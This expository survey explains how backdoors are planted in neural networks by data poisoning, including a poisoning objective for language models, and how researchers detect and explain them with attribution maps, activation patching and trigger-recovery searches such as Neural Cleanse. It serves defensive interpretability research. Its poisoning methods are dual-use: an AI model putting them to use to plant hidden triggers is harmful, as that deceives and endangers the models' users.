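# Finding a Backdoor's Trigger and Explaining How the Backdoor Works

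## What a backdoor is, and two ways to explain one

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone plants during training or by editing the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs correctly but label a stop sign "speed limit" when it has a yellow sticker on it. A language model with a backdoor might write normal English until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then switch to French. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger, but the network's users usually do not, and routine testing is unlikely to reveal it because routine test inputs do not contain it.

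Researchers explain such behaviour in two ways. They can identify the part of the input responsible, here the sticker or the phrase, or they can describe the computation inside the network that turns the sticker into a wrong label. A researcher can correctly identify the sticker and still know almost nothing about the computation. People easily confuse the two explanations because a heat map with a bright spot over the sticker looks like an account of what the network is doing.

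### How data poisoning plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated the attack on image classifiers. They were worried about outsourced training. Training a large network is expensive, so a user may send the design and the data to a contractor, who returns the trained weights. The user then checks the network's accuracy on images held back for testing. A dishonest contractor therefore has to keep accuracy high on ordinary images while making the network mislabel images with the trigger.

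Poisoning the training set achieves both. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, and gave them labels of their choice. They then trained the network on the originals and copies together. For handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

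For American road signs, they used three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three points of the 90.0% achieved by a network without a backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

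Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, write down the training objective for the language-model version of the attack. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and here the loss has two parts:

total loss = average loss on clean examples (x, y) + λ × average loss on poisoned examples (x′, y′)

In the poisoned part, x′ is an ordinary input x with the trigger inserted, and y′ is the output the attacker wants instead of the correct y. The weight λ sets how much the poisoned examples count. Training on the poisoned part installs the backdoor, while the clean part keeps the network useful so that it doesn't attract suspicion. Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of 1,000 examples in their experiments.

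Both parts of the loss depend only on outputs. Two networks that produce the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently, so knowing exactly how an attacker trained a network does not settle how the backdoor works. The loss also doesn't specify what the network should do with inputs missing from the training data. If the attacker puts the sticker only on stop signs, no training example shows a yield sign with a sticker, and the network's response to one depends on how it happened to implement the rule.

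The standard measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give it as a conditional probability, with T as the operation that adds the trigger:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target, given that the true label of x is not the target ]

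The condition matters because a speed-limit sign with a sticker that is classified as "speed limit" is not a success for the attacker. Gu and colleagues reported the same quantity as an error rate against the attacker's labels, so in their results a low error on triggered images means a strong attack. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) also reports how often a pattern other than the planted one produces the target label. It calls this the success rate "with a wrong key", which an attacker would like to be zero.

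### What a comparison of outputs establishes

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a stop sign as "stop", but classifies the same photograph with a sticker on the sign as "speed limit". Only the sticker differs, so it caused the change in output. The sticker therefore has input-level causal relevance, which means that changing that part of the input would change the output. We can establish this by running the network once on each photograph, without examining its internals.

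Attribution methods extend the comparison to many parts of the input at once. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving each feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline input from which the supposed cause is absent. For images they suggest an all-black picture as the baseline. For a backdoor the natural choice is the same image without the trigger. Their own method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and averages how sensitive the output F is to each feature along the way:

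attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the path from b to x

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the whole change in the output. When x and b differ only in the sticker, the factor in brackets is zero for every pixel outside the sticker, so the attributions of the sticker's pixels add up to the entire change.

Averaging the gradients can reveal an input's effect when the gradient at a single point misses it. For example, if a network computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2. But the curve is already flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and attributes none of the rise to x. A simple gradient map could similarly miss a trigger strong enough to push a network into such a flat region.

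Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that if two networks give equal outputs on all inputs, their attributions must be identical. They argue that attribution divides credit among inputs, and that training can reach different weights for the same function just because it started from different random values. The requirement is still in use; *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its method satisfies it. The requirement seems right for assigning credit, but it also means that when two mechanisms compute the same function, this kind of attribution cannot show which one a network has, even with a sharper heat map.

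### What a mechanistic explanation has to cover

A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal components produce a behaviour, what each of them does and how they work together. Philosophers disagree about what counts as an explanation, but answering three questions explains much of how a backdoor works: what detects the trigger, how the resulting signal travels through the network, and how it displaces the normal output. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) use this division in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, a study of a Latin trigger planted in the language model Gaperon.

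Gu and colleagues began with a simple design in which one network classifies signs, another detects only the trigger, and a final layer substitutes the attacker's label whenever the trigger network is active. An attacker cannot build this because the user fixes the design, so training has to fit the same behavior into the existing weights. In their digit classifiers, they found first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. The road-sign classifiers had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for patterns) were active only when the trigger was present.

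They then tested whether these neurons had any effect. They multiplied the neurons' incoming weights by up to 100 and retrained the later layers of the network on Swedish road signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell from 61.6% without amplification to 30.8% when the weights were multiplied by 100. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, but only about half as much, from 74.9% to 59.4%. This is decent evidence that the neurons detected the trigger, but how their activity led to a wrong label remained unknown.

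Language models have different components. A transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it. Attention heads copy information from some positions to others, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, slightly simplified:

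hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where hᵢ is the stream after layer i, aᵢ is the sum of what that layer's heads add, and mᵢ is what its MLP adds. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A trigger several words back can therefore influence the next token only if attention heads carry information about it forward. And since everything enters the stream by addition, an experimenter can take out or replace one component's contribution and leave the others as they were, at least until later layers react to the change.

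### Tests on the inside of a network

The least intrusive tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, which are the numbers its components produce for a given input. If a probe at some layer can separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones, that layer contains information about the trigger. This does not show whether any later component uses that information.

To find out, the experimenter has to intervene in the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, so the experimenter can check whether the triggered behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. A crude replacement can also put later layers into states that never arise in normal use, and the backdoor may then stop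 working only because the ablation damaged the network in general.

Activation patching is more controlled, because it replaces an activation with one that the same network produced on a closely matched input. For a backdoor the procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the network on a triggered input and store its internal activations.
2. Run it on the same input with the trigger removed or replaced, and record the output.
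3. Repeat the run without the trigger, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored from the triggered run.

If the attacker's output comes back, the overwritten component was carrying something that matters. The usual measure is recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the same output measure taken in a different run, typically the difference between two logits, such as "speed limit" minus "stop". Recovery is 0 if the swap had no effect and 1, or 100%, if it fully restored the behaviour. In this formula, "clean" means the run in which the behaviour of interest occurs. For a backdoor, that is the run with the trigger, even though a clean example in the poisoning formula is one without the trigger.

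Copying a component's activations from the triggered run into the trigger-free run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary to sustain it, and neither result implies the other. Ablating the component on a triggered input is a rougher test of necessity.

A component can be "sufficient" to restore a behavior even if it is only part of the circuit that produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings "Prize" back, because that activation already reflects the head's output. An experimenter who stopped there would miss the attention head.

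The choice of corrupted input also matters. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to its key words with swapping those words for similar ones. When they looked for the layers GPT-2 XL uses to recall facts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into unfamiliar states, and they recommend swapping words instead.

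Even a successful patch can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes cases where replacing a single direction within an activation changes the output exactly as predicted, although the model does not normally use that direction. In these cases, the direction combines a component that tracks the right information but has no effect with an unrelated component that does affect the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly counts evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

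### Three networks with the same attribution

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. Three road-sign networks each score an image for stop, speed limit and yield, in that order, and output the sign with the highest score. An ordinary stop sign scores (6, 1, 0) and an ordinary yield sign scores (0, 1, 6). Each network has a backdoor triggered by the same sticker, which is either fully present or absent.

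In network A, a trigger detector adds 6 to the speed-limit score. In network B, the detector sets the stop score to 0. Network C has two detectors that can each add 6 to the speed-limit score, but a cap limits their combined contribution to 6.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with sticker | (6, 7, 0): speed limit | (0, 1, 0): speed limit | (6, 7, 0): speed limit |
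| Speed limit minus stop, with sticker | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Speed limit minus stop, sticker removed | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Yield sign with sticker | (0, 7, 6): speed limit | (0, 1, 6): yield | (0, 7, 6): speed limit |
| Stop sign with sticker, one detector removed | (6, 1, 0): stop | (6, 1, 0): stop | (6, 7, 0): speed limit |

On stop signs, removing the sticker moves the margin between speed limit and stop from +1 to −5 in every network. In every network, an attribution that explains this margin and treats the sticker as one feature gives it +6, and the attack success rate on stop signs is 100%. But the sticker also makes A and C misclassify yield signs, while B is unaffected, so B's success rate drops to 50% on an even mix of stop and yield signs.

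Testing yield signs would distinguish A from B. So would reading the three scores separately, since the sticker raises the speed-limit score in A and lowers the stop score in B. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a difference between scores doesn't show which score changed. This problem affects patching as much as attribution, since copying the active detector into a trigger-free run gives 100% recovery on the margin in both networks.

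No test of inputs and outputs can tell A and C apart, because they give the same scores for every sign, with or without the sticker. (If stickers could be faint and the detectors responded in proportion, such a test would work, because at half strength C would reach its cap of 6 while A added only 3.) Intervening on the network does tell them apart. Deleting A's detector disables the backdoor, but deleting either one of C's detectors changes nothing, because the other still supplies the full 6. A defender might find one of C's detectors, switch it on in a run without the trigger, and see the wrong label appear. That detector would be sufficient for the backdoor but not necessary, so removing it would leave the network as dangerous as before.

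Real networks contain such backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do a task. The compensation they report is partial, around 70% in one case, so a necessity test still detects the original heads. Other components work only in combination. If a backdoor needs two detectors to be active together, restoring only one has no effect and removing either one stops the behaviour, so a sufficiency test on single components would miss both. These two cases are a good reason to patch in both directions.

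In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) compares two systems that perform modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, with identical answers and identical confidence. One stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies a single shared rule. Changing one stored answer can leave the rest unchanged, while changing the rule shifts many answers together. For the numbers 0 to 4, Lžičař calculates that the stored table allows 100 independent small changes to the predictions and the shared rule allows 4. These counts depend on specifying beforehand which internal changes each mechanism permits. That choice has to be justified by the network's design or by interventions, because both mechanisms produce the same predictions.

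## Image classifiers with a planted patch: what saliency maps show

A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image, usually with brighter colours for the pixels that mattered more. Saliency maps are difficult to check because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relied on. Researchers can ask people whether a map looks sensible, but people tend to judge it by what they would have looked at themselves. Researchers can also delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes, but it may change only because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data.

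Saliency maps can be checked against a planted trigger, because the experimenter knows where the patch is and knows that adding it changes the label. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used planted triggers to score seven saliency methods. In their opening example, they trained a network to label any image with a yellow square as "tench", a kind of fish. For an ordinary photograph of a harvester, the map correctly highlighted the harvester. When they added the square to the bottom right corner, the network labeled the photograph "tench", but the map highlighted some hay instead of the square.

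### How the methods make a map

Occlusion slides a small window across the image, covering one part at a time, and maps how much the predicted class's score changes at each position. Feature ablation does the same with fixed groups of pixels. LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a linear formula that predicts the class probability based on which regions are visible. Each region's weight in that formula sets its brightness on the map. All three methods run the network many times and use only its outputs.

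Gradient methods do use the network's internals. The plainest one, which Lin and colleagues call backpropagation, calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals along the way, which gives a cleaner picture. Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids, each active where the image contains some pattern:

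map = enlarge( max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …) )

Here A₁, A₂ and so on are the grids, and each weight w is the average gradient of the class score over that grid's cells. Enlarging the result to the size of the image makes Grad-CAM maps blurry. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the blurry map by the guided backpropagation map, so a pixel is bright in the final map only if it is bright in both.

Occlusion measures the effect of hiding a whole window of the image. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, so it can miss a trigger that has pushed the network into a flat region, where small changes to the input barely affect the output.

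### Scoring a map against the planted patch

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 models built on three standard networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) and trained on ImageNet, a collection of a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Half of the models had a single target label, and their trigger was a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target labels each, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. The study used 100 test images.

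To compare a map with the patch, they first ran an edge detector over the map and drew the smallest rectangle around all the edges it found. They then calculated the intersection over union, or IOU:

IOU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Suppose the patch has 9 pixels and a map marks 12, of which 8 are inside the patch. The two regions share 8 pixels and together cover 9 + 12 − 8 = 13, so the IOU is 8/13, or about 0.62. The score falls if the map misses part of the patch or marks pixels outside it.

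IOU measures only location. The recovering rate tests whether the marked region mattered to the network, by replacing its pixels with those of the original photograph and counting how often the correct label comes back. Because the replacement pixels come from the same photograph, they leave no holes in the image. The recovering difference counts the pixels that still differ from the original after the replacement. A map that marked the entire image would get the best possible score on both measures, so neither is very informative without the IOU.

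No method had the highest IOU in every case. Plain gradients had the highest in four of the six single-target AlexNet models. But on VGG-16 with a corner trigger, their IOU fell from 0.54 for the smallest square to 0.27 for the largest, and the recovering rate fell from 0.73 to 0.24. The maps traced only the edges of the large squares. Occlusion and feature ablation did better when the trigger was always in the corner than when its position was random, because their fixed windows and groups often cut across a randomly placed patch.

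LIME had the highest recovering rate in 8 of the 18 single-target models and 14 of the 18 other models. Lin and colleagues conclude that only one of the seven methods uncovers the entire trigger. However, in the six models whose triggers differed in shape, LIME's recovering rate was between 0.75 and 1.00, but its IOU never exceeded 0.18. A rectangle much larger than the trigger would produce that combination. Grad-CAM had similar results on ResNet-50 with the smallest corner square, with a recovering rate of 1.00 and an IOU of 0.16.

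The gradient map failed on an AlexNet model with a small trigger, although it marked nearly the whole patch. Replacing the marked pixels didn't correct the label, because the few remaining trigger pixels still caused the error. So this network didn't need the whole patch to give the wrong label.

### Patterns that nobody planted

Scoring a saliency map against the planted patch assumes that the network detects the whole patch and nothing else. Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*. If the network has learned only one corner of the patch, a map that marks only that corner is correct but gets a low IOU.

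Ya and colleagues also found simpler problems with Lin and colleagues' scoring. Lin and colleagues took absolute values of the gradients for some methods but not others, drew rectangles instead of using the marked pixels, and used a fixed brightness threshold to decide which pixels counted as marked. The threshold mattered most, because the same value can select very different numbers of pixels in different images. Ya and colleagues always select as many pixels as the trigger contains. For a 9-pixel patch, a map with 8 of its 9 brightest pixels inside the patch would score 8/10, or 0.80.

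The tests of both scoring rules used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on GTSRB (German traffic signs). With a white 3 × 3 square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, LIME's IOU was 0.002 under the old rule and 0.979 under the new one. LIME's average IOU over four triggers was joint last among the seven methods under the old rule and first under the new one. Anyone comparing saliency methods by IOU should probably check the scoring rule before looking at the results.

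Trigger generalisation remains the main objection even with better scoring: a backdoor can also respond to patterns other than the planted one. Ya and colleagues used an optimisation search to generate 1,000 patterns that push images towards the attacker's label. Many were far from the planted square and had a lower loss, so they triggered the target label more reliably. They counted a pattern as working if its loss was below 1.5 times that of the planted trigger. On CIFAR-10 all 1,000 patterns worked, but only 42% overlapped the planted square with an IOU above 0.3. Two other search methods gave 19% and 10%. On traffic signs, between 83% and 90% of the working patterns overlapped the planted square, but the IOU threshold was lower, at 0.18. The extent of the problem therefore depends a lot on the dataset.

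Two triggered images illustrate the consequence, one with the planted trigger and the other with a different pattern that also activates the backdoor. For each image, the table gives each method's intersection over union (IOU) with the pattern and its rank among the three methods.

| Method | Planted trigger | Another working trigger |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 (first) | 0.13 (third) |
| Plain gradients | 0.47 (second) | 0.28 (second) |
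| Feature ablation | 0.42 (third) | 0.50 (first) |

The average rankings shift less than in this illustration. With generated triggers instead of planted ones, LIME fell from first place to a tie for first with occlusion and feature ablation on CIFAR-10, and from first to third on traffic signs. Its CIFAR-10 scores did drop sharply, from at least 0.96 for the planted triggers to between 0.07 and 0.31 for the three generated ones.

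That drop may occur because LIME is worse at locating the generated patterns, or because the network uses only some of each pattern's pixels, in which case LIME could be right to leave out the others. The IOU can't distinguish between these explanations because it again treats the whole pattern as the correct answer.

Their repair is to train a network that responds to the planted trigger and to little else. Each round of training has two steps. First, a search finds a rival pattern that sets off the backdoor but hardly overlaps the planted trigger. Then the network trains on a loss with three parts:

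total loss = loss on clean images + λ₃ × loss on images with the planted trigger + λ₄ × loss on images with the rival pattern

Images in the second part are given the attacker's label. Images in the third part keep their true labels, so the network learns to ignore the rival. The next round is a search for a new rival in the updated network.

On CIFAR-10, only 63 of 1,000 generated patterns still worked after this training, and all 63 overlapped the planted trigger. The search settings were adjusted for each network, so the drop from 1,000 to 63 is not an exact comparison. A different search method found 12 working patterns, two of which did not overlap the planted trigger enough. The repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91.7% to 78.3% and the attack success rate from 97.4% to 93.7%. On traffic signs, accuracy fell by less than four points.

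With the repaired networks, LIME ranked first, occlusion second and feature ablation third on both datasets. Ten people who graded maps for ten traffic-sign images produced the same ranking. This supports the scores somewhat, but people can't see what the network uses by looking at a map either. The new scoring rule had already given this order before the repair, so the repair mainly provides better grounds for treating the patch as the correct answer.

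This work has two limits. The first is that a network can have patterns that push most images towards one label even if nobody has planted a backdoor in it. Ya and colleagues admit that these are very difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell apart from generalised triggers, so some of what they call trigger generalisation may be an ordinary weakness of image classifiers. They think their training lowers accuracy because it suppresses both kinds of pattern. The second limit is that an attacker has no reason to apply the repair, so a map that performs well on a repaired network may still be hard to interpret on a real backdoored one, where many patterns produce the attacker's label.

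### BackX and its criteria for a fair test

BackX is a benchmark that Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They begin with four criteria for any test of attribution methods:

1. The test must not change the network it is explaining, for instance by retraining it.
2. The test images must stay close to those the network was trained on.
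3. There must be a correct attribution to compare the map with.
4. The score must change when the attribution changes.

BackX's developers rate it at 3.5 out of 4 and no other benchmark above 3, though they also chose the criteria. On the third criterion, they argue that Lin and colleagues' earlier benchmark doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone causes the change of label.

BackX takes a triggered image, selects the pixels that a map ranks highest, and replaces them with pixels from the clean image. It then measures the attack success rate that remains. It also measures trigger recall, the share of the trigger that the map has marked, and how much of the trigger's effect on the target score survives the replacement:

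remaining effect = (restored − clean) / (triggered − clean)

Each term is the score for the attacker's label on that version of the image. A result of 1 means the replacement made no difference, and 0 means it removed the effect completely. A second fraction measures how far the true label's score has recovered. These fractions have the same form as the recovery measure in activation patching, except that the experimenter swaps pixels instead of internal activations. Both scores matter because replacing the pixels a map picks out could lower the attacker's score without restoring the correct answer.

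In BackX, Yang and colleagues compared nine saliency methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, using two attacks. One added a half-transparent watermark, and the other added an invisible trigger that differed for every image. With the watermark, gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while methods related to integrated gradients did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. Grad-CAM and similar methods generally did worse than both groups. All nine methods were better at lowering the score for the attacker's class than at restoring the score for the true class, and a more visible watermark was not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues left out LIME and occlusion, the top two methods in Ya and colleagues' ranking, because they considered them unreliable and slow.

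BackX only partly answers the objection about trigger generalisation. Yang and colleagues argue that the trigger alone changes the label, citing attack success rates of up to 100% and training with the watermark over many different images. This is good evidence that the trigger is sufficient, but the network might use only part of the watermark, and other patterns might work as well. Ruling that out would require searching for such patterns, and their argument doesn't rely on such a search.

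Trigger recall therefore has the same weakness as IOU, since a map loses points for leaving out trigger pixels that the network ignores. The replacement measures avoid this penalty if the map marks the part of the trigger that the network uses, because replacing that part stops the backdoor. But when several parts of the trigger can each activate the backdoor alone, a map that correctly marks only one of them scores badly, because replacing that part changes nothing.

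### Rediscovering a planted trigger

Another way to judge these tools is by whether they would help someone find a fault in a network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in an ImageNet classifier. They chose triggers that people could recognise and describe, four of each of three types.

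| Type of trigger | Example | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant-skin texture makes any image "ice cream" | 82.0% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork makes any image a "cicada" | 30.8% to 42.8% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on one kind of object. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet "orangutan", but the training data also included stars on other objects, with those objects labelled correctly. This backdoor requires the network to recognise both the star and the wallet, so a saliency map that marked only the star would be incomplete, even though it would match the planted patch exactly.

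One study tested 16 attribution methods on images with patch triggers, measuring how closely each map correlated with the region the patch covered. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector, which is a very weak baseline because it uses only the image and would produce the same map for any network.

Differences between the tests may explain the apparent conflict with LIME's near-perfect scores on CIFAR-10. Ya and colleagues used nine white pixels in small images. Casper and colleagues used 64 × 64 pictures in 224 × 224 photographs, placed them at random, varied their colours and added noise. They also blurred the pictures' edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border. A method that can find a bright square in a fixed corner may not find a trigger that is less conspicuous.

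Casper and colleagues have a more basic criticism, which would apply even if the maps were perfect. A map explains the network's output on an image that the user already has. Someone who doesn't know about the smiley has no reason to own photographs with smileys on them, and anyone who does own some could notice without a map that the network calls them bullfrogs.

Casper and colleagues therefore also tested seven methods that construct images from scratch to produce a chosen output. They judged each method by how much its pictures helped people identify the planted trigger. The method that did best on average adjusts the internal settings of an image generator until it produces a patch that makes the network mislabel many different photographs. They warn that a generated patch may look like a fork to a person while the network responds to some other pattern hidden in it. To reduce this risk,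 one of their two new methods searches through natural images instead of generating artificial ones.

### Triggers in medical images

A trigger, unlike the patches described so far, need not have a definite place in the image. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) tested three kinds of trigger in medical classifiers, poisoning 10% of the data each time.

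The first trigger was for a network that detects tumours in brain scans. These scans have a uniformly black background, so Nikulins and colleagues changed every background pixel from 0 to 1, which a person would not see. The network then classified every healthy scan with the trigger as "tumour". The plain gradient map clearly highlighted the background, but Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient highlighted other parts of the image. Input×Gradient probably missed the background because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The trigger pixels are almost black, so their scores stay small however much the network depends on them.

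The plain gradient map also partly highlighted the background of a tumour scan without the trigger. Nikulins and colleagues interpret this as the network checking for the backdoor. They could be right, since a network with this backdoor should be sensitive to changes in the background. But a network without a backdoor might be too, and only a map from such a network could show whether the backdoor explains the highlighting.

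Their second trigger, a fixed, random-looking pattern that slightly warped the whole brain scan, had a 96% attack success rate. When they added or removed pixels in the order of importance given by each saliency map, the network's output changed erratically. They suggest this is because the distortion and the brain's ordinary features occupy the same pixels, so their contributions are hard to separate. Ya and colleagues had excluded triggers that cover the whole image for a similar reason, because comparing the pixels a map highlights with the trigger's location is uninformative when the trigger covers every pixel.

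The third trigger was pen marks, which doctors sometimes draw beside a mole. The researchers took 335 marked photographs from a skin-cancer dataset, 294 of them benign, and labelled them all malignant. The attack success rate was again 96%, and all three kinds of map highlighted the pen marks and ignored the mole. The map images are better evidence of this than the pixel-removal test, in which they replaced pixels with white. The network classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence, so removing enough pixels would produce the attacker's label anyway.

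This case is also the most realistic, because doctors had already made the marks. If most of the marked photographs in a dataset happened to show cancers, a network could learn the same rule without an attacker. A doctor who saw the map would know at once not to trust the diagnosis, even without knowing how the network detects ink.

### What a perfect map would leave open

Someone who controls the training can also produce a network whose saliency maps highlight irrelevant regions. But if nobody has done this, a method marks exactly the yellow square in every image the network calls "tench", and replacing those pixels always restores the correct label, the map would be a correct and useful account of the input.

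A saliency map that highlights the square still wouldn't show which of its features the network detects. The network might respond to the colour, the straight edges, the contrast with the surroundings or the position in the corner, and a sharper map wouldn't separate these because they all occupy the same pixels. An experimenter could narrow down the answer by testing new images with blue squares, yellow circles and squares in other places. The map also wouldn't reveal other patterns that produce "tench", since it only covers images that someone has thought to test.

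How the network computes its output would also remain unknown. Measuring the scores for "tench" and "harvester" separately, as in BackX, could show which of them the square changes. But it would not identify the neurons responsible, or show whether the network has one detector for the square or several that can replace each other, as in the invented road-sign network C.

Maps can also be made from a network's internal layers, but the result depends on which layer the researcher chooses. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) measures attention, or how heavily a layer draws on each part of the image, in models that list the objects in a picture and the relations between them. In one of these models, the backdoor lowered the trigger's share of attention in the last layer from 0.63% to 0.57% but raised it in the layer before from 0.44% to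 15.3%. A researcher who looked only at the last layer would have missed this increase. Like a successful probe, the increase shows that the earlier layer took in information from the trigger's location, but not that the output depends on that information.

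## Searching for a trigger nobody has disclosed

Trigger recovery starts from the model alone, whereas saliency maps need an image that already contains the trigger. Without knowing what the trigger looks like, the defender searches for an input that activates the backdoor. The search needs a way to score candidates, and the choice of score largely determines which triggers it can find.

### The smallest pattern that changes every label

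*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) turned trigger recovery for image classifiers into an optimisation problem. The defender needs the network and some correctly labelled images. Making an ordinary network classify every traffic sign as "speed limit" should require changing much of each image, but in a backdoored network a small sticker is enough. For each label, the method therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to images from all other classes.

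The search adjusts a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

It looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss for the target label on x′ + λ × sum of the mask values

The first term is low when the model gives the altered images the target label, and the second is low when the pattern is small. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern worked on more than 99% of the images.

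This produces a pattern for every label, whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. To decide which patterns are suspicious, they compare the sizes:

anomaly index = distance from the median size / (1.4826 × median of all such distances)

Suppose a network has five labels, and the smallest working patterns cover 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median distance is 10. The 20-pixel pattern has an index of 70/14.8, or about 4.7. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its pattern is unusually small and its index is above 2.

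All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks stayed below 2. The test was less precise about which labels the attacker had targeted. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. Wang and colleagues argue that these labels are easier to attack, so the warning is still useful.

A small pattern that works as a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a search on CIFAR-10 that produced a pattern resembling an airplane, which made the network predict "airplane" although nobody had poisoned that class. The size test can also miss real triggers. A trigger that imitates a natural reflection is hard to notice but covers a large area, so its size looks normal even if the search reconstructs it. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points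 out that these searches assume a fixed pattern of pixels, so they fail on triggers such as a change of artistic style.

### Why the recovered pattern differs from the planted one

Even when *Neural Cleanse* flagged the right label, the pattern it recovered was smaller than the planted trigger. The table gives the size of each as the sum of its mask values. For a solid patch, this sum is the number of pixels.

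| Network | Planted trigger | Recovered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces from PubFig | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The first four networks learned from poisoned data to respond to a white square, and the recovered patterns appeared in the same place as the square, though often with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. The two Trojan networks came from an attack that designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly. Their recovered patterns appeared elsewhere in the image and looked nothing like the original triggers. All six recovered patterns still activated the backdoor on more than 97.5% of images.

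Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the search penalises size, so it drops any pixels it doesn't need. If a corner of the square is missing from the recovered pattern, we can't tell from the pattern alone whether the network ignores that corner or responds to it but doesn't need it when the rest is present.

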